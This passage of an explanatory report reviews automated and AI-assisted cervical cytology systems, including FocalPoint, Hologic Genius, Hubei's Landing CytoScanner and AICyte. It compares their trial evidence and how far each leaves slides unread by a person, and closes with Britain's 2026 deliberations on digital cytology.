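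FocalPoint's status in the United States is less clear. Aetna still classes it as a medically necessary adjunct to screening, in a policy recent enough to cover the Teal Wand, an at-home sampling device. But the same line names PAPNET, which left the American market years ago, so the listing is poor evidence that laboratories still use FocalPoint or that BD still sells it.

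## Do newer AI systems clear cervical slides without a reader?

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, the digital successor to its ThinPrep Imaging System, selects cells on every slide for a person to judge and clears none itself. Its American licence has no counterpart to FocalPoint's "no further review" (NFR) category. In China, researchers have proposed letting software alone report half of all slides as negative, twice FocalPoint's limit, but their evidence comes from slides that people had already reported. A Chinese programme that screened 700,000 women had people quickly check every negative slide.

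### A gallery of cells

Genius photographs the whole area of cells on a ThinPrep slide. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, a typical image has more than six billion pixels and shows between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. A convolutional neural network then selects the cells and clusters most likely to matter. Networks of this type learn from example images which visual patterns to use, whereas NeoPath's engineers chose which measurements their software took of each cell.

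The reader sees a gallery of five rows with six pictures in each, and can call up six more per row. The first four rows prioritize abnormal cells, followed by the cell types that show whether the sample is adequate. The fifth row is for infectious organisms. The software also counts the squamous cells on the slide, but the output the FDA describes includes no score or rank for the whole slide.

The cytotechnologist must look at the entire gallery before giving a result. They can zoom in on any part of the image, and should examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still unsure. The FDA licensed the system only "to aid in cervical cancer screening", with a person responsible for every result.

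A reader who stops at the gallery still does not see most of the slide. The gallery first shows 30 small pictures, whereas the ThinPrep Imaging System shows whole fields with the surrounding cells. Hologic tested the selection by scanning 30 abnormal slides nine times each and having three cytotechnologists review every gallery. The reader found at least one abnormal picture in all 810 reviews, with a median of 13 per review. But because the test used only 30 slides, the gallery could still fail on as many as 10% of abnormal slides, by the rule of three.

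### What the Genius trial found

The trial used 1,994 slides from four American laboratories. Just over half were negative, so abnormal slides were far more common than in routine screening. The abnormal slides included about 225 each of ASCUS, LSIL, HSIL and ASC-H (atypical cells that might be HSIL), and about 20 cancers.

At each laboratory, three teams, each with one cytotechnologist and one pathologist, independently read all the local slides. They read the slides manually, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, then with Genius, with at least 14 days between readings. A panel of three further teams set the reference diagnosis.

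| Reference diagnosis | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, ThinPrep Imaging System | Sensitivity, Genius | Specificity, manual | Specificity, Genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS or worse | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| LSIL or worse | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| ASC-H or worse | 79.6% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

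At thresholds of LSIL and above, Genius had higher sensitivity than manual reading but lower specificity, and both differences were statistically significant. Nearly all of the sensitivity gain for HSIL or worse came from one laboratory, where sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. At the other three combined, sensitivity was 80.1% with manual reading and 80.7% with Genius, though one of the three had a drop of 10 percentage points. As in the ThinPrep approval trial, the system seems to have helped most where manual reading was weakest.

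Genius also did not reduce the error that matters most for a rule-out, which is calling an HSIL slide negative. Readers did this in 23 of 762 readings with each method. Sensitivity was higher with Genius because readers more often graded HSIL slides as HSIL instead of as a milder abnormality.

The same team called the same HSIL slide negative both times in only one instance. Most of these errors therefore look more like lapses than the result of abnormalities that nobody could have seen. Readers called cancers negative in four of 96 readings with Genius and one of 96 manual readings, too few to compare.

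Readers were more sensitive with Genius but also raised more false alarms. On slides that the panel considered negative, they reported LSIL or worse in 3.3% of readings with Genius and 1.8% without it, or about 150 more false alarms per 10,000 negative slides. Readers also did better with Genius on inadequate slides, a weakness of the ThinPrep Imaging System in its own trial. They avoided passing these slides as negative in 82 of 102 readings, compared with 63 manually, and the automatic cell count may have helped.

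The 12 cytotechnologists using Genius worked fast, with median times between 46 and 148 seconds a slide. The FDA counts each Genius review as half a slide, as it does a fields-only reading on the older guided systems. The agency found little relation between the readers' speed and accuracy, but 12 people are too few to rule one out, and they were not working full days on the study.

### A quick look at nine slides in ten

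In 2017 and 2018, a screening programme in Hubei province used the Landing CytoScanner software in a way much closer to NFR. The programme screened 703,103 women, as Bao, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*. The developers had trained the software on 103,793 pictures of cells, using only those that two cytologists had classified the same way. Leaving out disputed cells gives cleaner training data but also removes the borderline examples that are hardest to classify.

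The software gives each cell a score from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into one for the slide:

S = Σ e^(−m) S_m / Σ e^(−m),

where S_m is the score of the m-th cell. If the cells run from most to least suspicious, as the weights imply, the top cell supplies 63% of the slide's score and the top three supply 95%. One cell at 0.9 among thousands at 0.1 would give the slide a score of 0.61. A score below 0.5 generally corresponds to a normal slide, so that single cell could be enough to make the slide abnormal.

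This is a fixed cut-off, which NeoPath's engineers had rejected because staining varies. Sending every sample to one laboratory reduced that risk in Hubei. Unlike a ranking, a fixed cut-off also lets the software classify more slides as abnormal when more women have disease.

There was also no limit on how many slides the software could classify as negative. It rejected 3.3% of slides as unsatisfactory and classified 4.9% as abnormal, leaving about 645,000 (92%) as negative. Cytotechnicians gave each of these a rapid review. British laboratories also gave their NFR slides a rapid review, but those were only about a fifth of the total.

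To see what this procedure missed, cytologists fully reread 63,811 randomly chosen negatives, mixed with abnormal slides so that they did not know the earlier result. They called 578 (0.9%) abnormal, of which 513 were ASC-US, 45 were ASC-H, 20 were LSIL and none were HSIL. At that rate, the negatives in the whole programme would include about 5,800 abnormal slides, about 660 of them LSIL or ASC-H. By the rule of three, up to about 30 of the negatives could have been HSIL.

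These figures may make the software look better than it is. Bao and colleagues treat the rapid review as part of the AI-assisted method, so people may have caught some of the software's mistakes before the rereading began. The cytologists who reread the slides also worked for Landing's laboratory, as did some of Bao's co-authors.

Biopsies of 6,697 women found 1,088 cases of CIN2+. When slides graded LSIL or worse counted as positive, AI-assisted reading had a sensitivity of 90.1%, compared with 84.3% for manual reading. One woman with CIN2+ had a slide classified as normal in AI-assisted reading, compared with 23 in manual reading.

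That comparison favours the software, because cytologists reread all the slides it called abnormal but only a tenth of those it called normal. The one missed case therefore represents about ten in the programme. Correcting for this narrows the gap in sensitivity from 5.8 points to about 4.9. But an estimate based on one case is very uncertain, and the true number of missed cases could be around 55, which would shrink the gap to less than a point.

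Biopsy results exist for only 24 of the women whose slides were read as normal with AI assistance. The programme did not send women to colposcopy for ASC-US alone, so nobody checked for disease in most of the women with the 578 disputed slides.

### Proposals to report slides unread

Other Chinese groups have tested software explicitly as a way to exclude negative slides. Each group compared the software's negative results with human readings of the same slides.

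| Study | Slides the software called negative | Share of all slides | Human reading abnormal | Human reading LSIL or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides* | 29,625 | 93% | 512 (1.7%) | 16 |
| *AICyte‐alone capabilities as an independent screener for triaging cervical cytology* (2024) | About 81,900 | 50% | About 980 (1.2%) | 49 |

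The AICyte study comes closest to a new NFR category. It ran 163,848 slides from four hospital systems through the software, made by Ruiqian Technologies of Suzhou, and set the cut-off so that the software would label half of them "not needing further review". Under the proposed protocol, a laboratory would report those slides as negative without a reader.

The software ranked slides well. It cleared only about 1% (49 women) of the slides that human readers had reported as LSIL or worse, whereas clearing a random half of all slides would have included about 2,270 of these. Of the 49 women, 18 had negative tissue results, eight had CIN1, and 23 had no tissue result.

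The AICyte and FocalPoint results are not directly comparable, though AICyte's look far better. In Manchester, clearing 54% of slides with FocalPoint would have missed 14.3% of known CIN2+, but Kitchener and colleagues counted disease in the tissue, including in women whose slides showed only borderline changes. AICyte cleared about 9% of all slides originally reported as abnormal, most of them with the mildest changes, and some of these slides may have come from women with CIN2+. The AICyte study, like NeoPath's trial, also counted abnormalities missed by both the reader and the software as correct negatives.

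AICyte's cleared half contained a larger share of abnormal slides than the 92% called negative in Hubei. This is also odd, because clearing fewer slides should lower that share. Hubei's software may be better, but the two studies also used different kinds of human readings. AICyte's came from routine reports at four hospital systems, whose readers probably disagree more with one another than a single panel in one laboratory does.

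An earlier evaluation of the same software, *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AICyte alone missed no HSIL or squamous cancer at the 50% cut-off. In the same study, pathologists using the software as an aid averaged 55 seconds a slide for the first 3,000 slides and 13 seconds for the last 6,000. At 13 seconds a slide, human review may add even less to the software's decision than the 90-second rapid reviews did in Manchester.

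In community screening, *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 83.1% for the model, compared with 85.4% and 90.1% for senior cytopathologists. The sensitivities are consistent with detecting 36 and 35 of 41 cases, so the study could easily have overlooked a real difference. Among 10,000 healthy women, the model's lower specificity would mean 700 more false alarms. These matter less if people then read the slides the model calls abnormal, but that would not catch the roughly one in eight cases the model missed.

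More recent trials have kept a reader for the main comparison. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) summarises a randomised crossover trial of 1,920 women at four Chinese centres. Four non-expert cytopathologists read the same slides with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.7% with it and 71.3% without, and specificity was similar. The result supports giving non-expert readers the software, but it does not show what would happen if nobody checked the slides that the software called negative. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) included triage as one of four reading modes for 108 cytopathologists, again using archived slides.

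These systems have had little testing on glandular disease. The Genius trial included only seven slides with atypical glandular cells, and readers using either method called them negative a third of the time. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, tested AICyte on a much larger set of 185, but as an aid to diagnosis. Ruiqian employed at least one of the researchers.

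### A computer reading after the HPV test

In 2018, Yu, Hyun and colleagues went further than any of these proposals and removed the cytoscreener, but only after an HPV test had identified the women at higher risk. In *Automated cervical screening and triage, based on HPV testing and computer-interpreted cytology*, they calculated a new risk score from FocalPoint's scans of liquid-based slides. They tested it on 1,839 HPV-positive women screened in 2010 at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large American health system, and used medical records to find out who had precancer.

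The strategy combined the score with a test for HPV types 16, 18 and 45, which carry a high risk of cancer. Women at higher risk would go straight to colposcopy, and the rest would have another test in a year.

| | HPV type and computer score | HPV type and human cytology |
|---|---|---|
| Women with CIN3 or its glandular equivalent sent straight to colposcopy | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| All HPV-positive women deferred for a year | 38.4% | 37.4% |

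The computer did about as well as the cytologists, but its score is only moderately good. Hou, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, list its area under the curve as 0.740 for CIN3 or worse. This means that if one woman with CIN3 or worse and one without are chosen at random, the first will have the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

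Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 1,000 HPV-positive women have CIN3 or its glandular equivalent. The automated strategy would defer 384 women, five of whom have the disease, or about one in 77. With human cytology, about one in 57 deferred women would have it. Either rate would be alarming if a laboratory had declared these women free of disease and returned them to routine screening for several years, but it is easier to accept when they will be tested again in a year. The system is used here to select women who need colposcopy now, and a low score is not treated as proof that a woman is free of disease.

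Yu and colleagues also checked the score in 243,807 women screened in 2016 and 2017, but only against their cytology results. A strong correlation with those results shows that the score tracks human readers' findings, but not whether it detects disease that those readers miss.

Later software reads dual-stained slides, which colour two proteins, p16 and Ki67. These rarely appear together in healthy cells, so the reader has a more definite sign to look for. *Closing the Automation Gap* reports that in a Kaiser study, one such program, Cytoreader-V2, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 57.8%. Human readers of the dual stain had 89.9% and 52.6%, and ordinary Pap cytology had 85.8% and 41.9%. For every 1,000 HPV-positive women without disease, the program would send about 160 fewer to colposcopy than Pap cytology would.

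### Beside FocalPoint

| System | What may go unread | Who can overrule it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPoint, US licence | Up to 25% of processed slides | Nobody has to look at a cleared slide | About 25,000 slides, expert reading |
| Genius, US licence | Cells outside the gallery | The reader, on every slide | 1,994 selected slides, expert reading |
| Landing CytoScanner, Hubei | No whole slide, but 92% got only a quick look | The cytotechnician at rapid review | 98,549 slides read both ways, with some biopsies |
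| AICyte, proposed protocol | Half of all slides | Nobody, for slides below the cut-off | 163,848 archived slides, original reports |
| HPV test and FocalPoint score, proposed | Every slide | Nobody reads the slide, but a retest follows in a year | 1,839 HPV-positive women, disease records |

The two American licences also reflect different levels of regulation. FocalPoint went through premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk devices. The FDA placed Genius in the middle risk class, where the manufacturer must meet set requirements for testing, labelling and training. Genius's trial had fewer than a tenth as many slides as FocalPoint's, which is easier to accept when a person judges every slide. The trial would be a weak basis for leaving slides unread, because its slides were selected and so cannot be used to estimate how many of the slides cleared in ordinary screening would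 be abnormal.

FocalPoint adjusts its thresholds to each laboratory's slides, which allowed the Welsh problem to develop. The Genius algorithm, according to the FDA's review, stays locked and does not learn from the slides it analyses. That makes its behaviour easier to audit, but it can still perform worse if a laboratory's slides change.

### Britain in 2026

British laboratories still read cervical slides by hand. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four governments on screening, has not recommended routine digital cytology. In 2023 it endorsed digital images for reporting tissue samples, but that decision did not cover cervical cells.

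The committee is reviewing the evidence on digital cytology after receiving a proposal through its open call, according to IBMS. The committee's research group has also advised on a planned evaluation in North Bristol, which should test whether digital reading is clinically no worse than manual reading, whether it saves time and how laboratories could introduce it. Scotland has already approved digital cytology in principle, on condition that a validation study shows it to be no worse than current practice.

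The main argument for newer AI systems is staffing, as it was for NFR. The share of cytology posts that are vacant could roughly double, to 28%, within five years as experienced staff retire. According to a model published in July 2026, Genius would cut the average time to review and report a slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. This would reduce the staff time needed for England's annual workload by 69%, from 103,151 hours to 31,842. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the difference is about 45 posts.

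Hologic funded the model, which leaves out the time and cost of scanning, storage, training and switching to the new system. The model also has no separate pathway for slides that staff must read manually because the digital image is unsuitable. Local estimates put these at up to 4% of slides. If each took the full 12.9 minutes on top of the digital review, the saving would fall only slightly, to about 65%. The IBMS paper identifies the assumed reading times as the largest influence on the result.

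IBMS wants the health service to begin controlled use now, with independent evaluation, and to spend the time saved on difficult cases, training and quality checks. It insists that trained staff remain responsible for interpreting and reporting every slide. The British Association for Cytopathology also welcomes the research in *New study highlights the potential of AI assisted digital cytology*, provided that any introduction follows the evidence and supports the expertise of the people doing the work. Neither body proposes a category of slides that go unread.

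The model assumes that digital and manual reading find the same amount of disease. It would still show a 69% saving in staff time if readers using Genius missed 8% of CIN2+, as guided readers did in MAVARIC. The American trial cannot establish whether the assumption holds in Britain, because it used expert slide diagnoses instead of biopsies and did not restrict its slides to HPV-positive women, among whom a missed case is much more likely.
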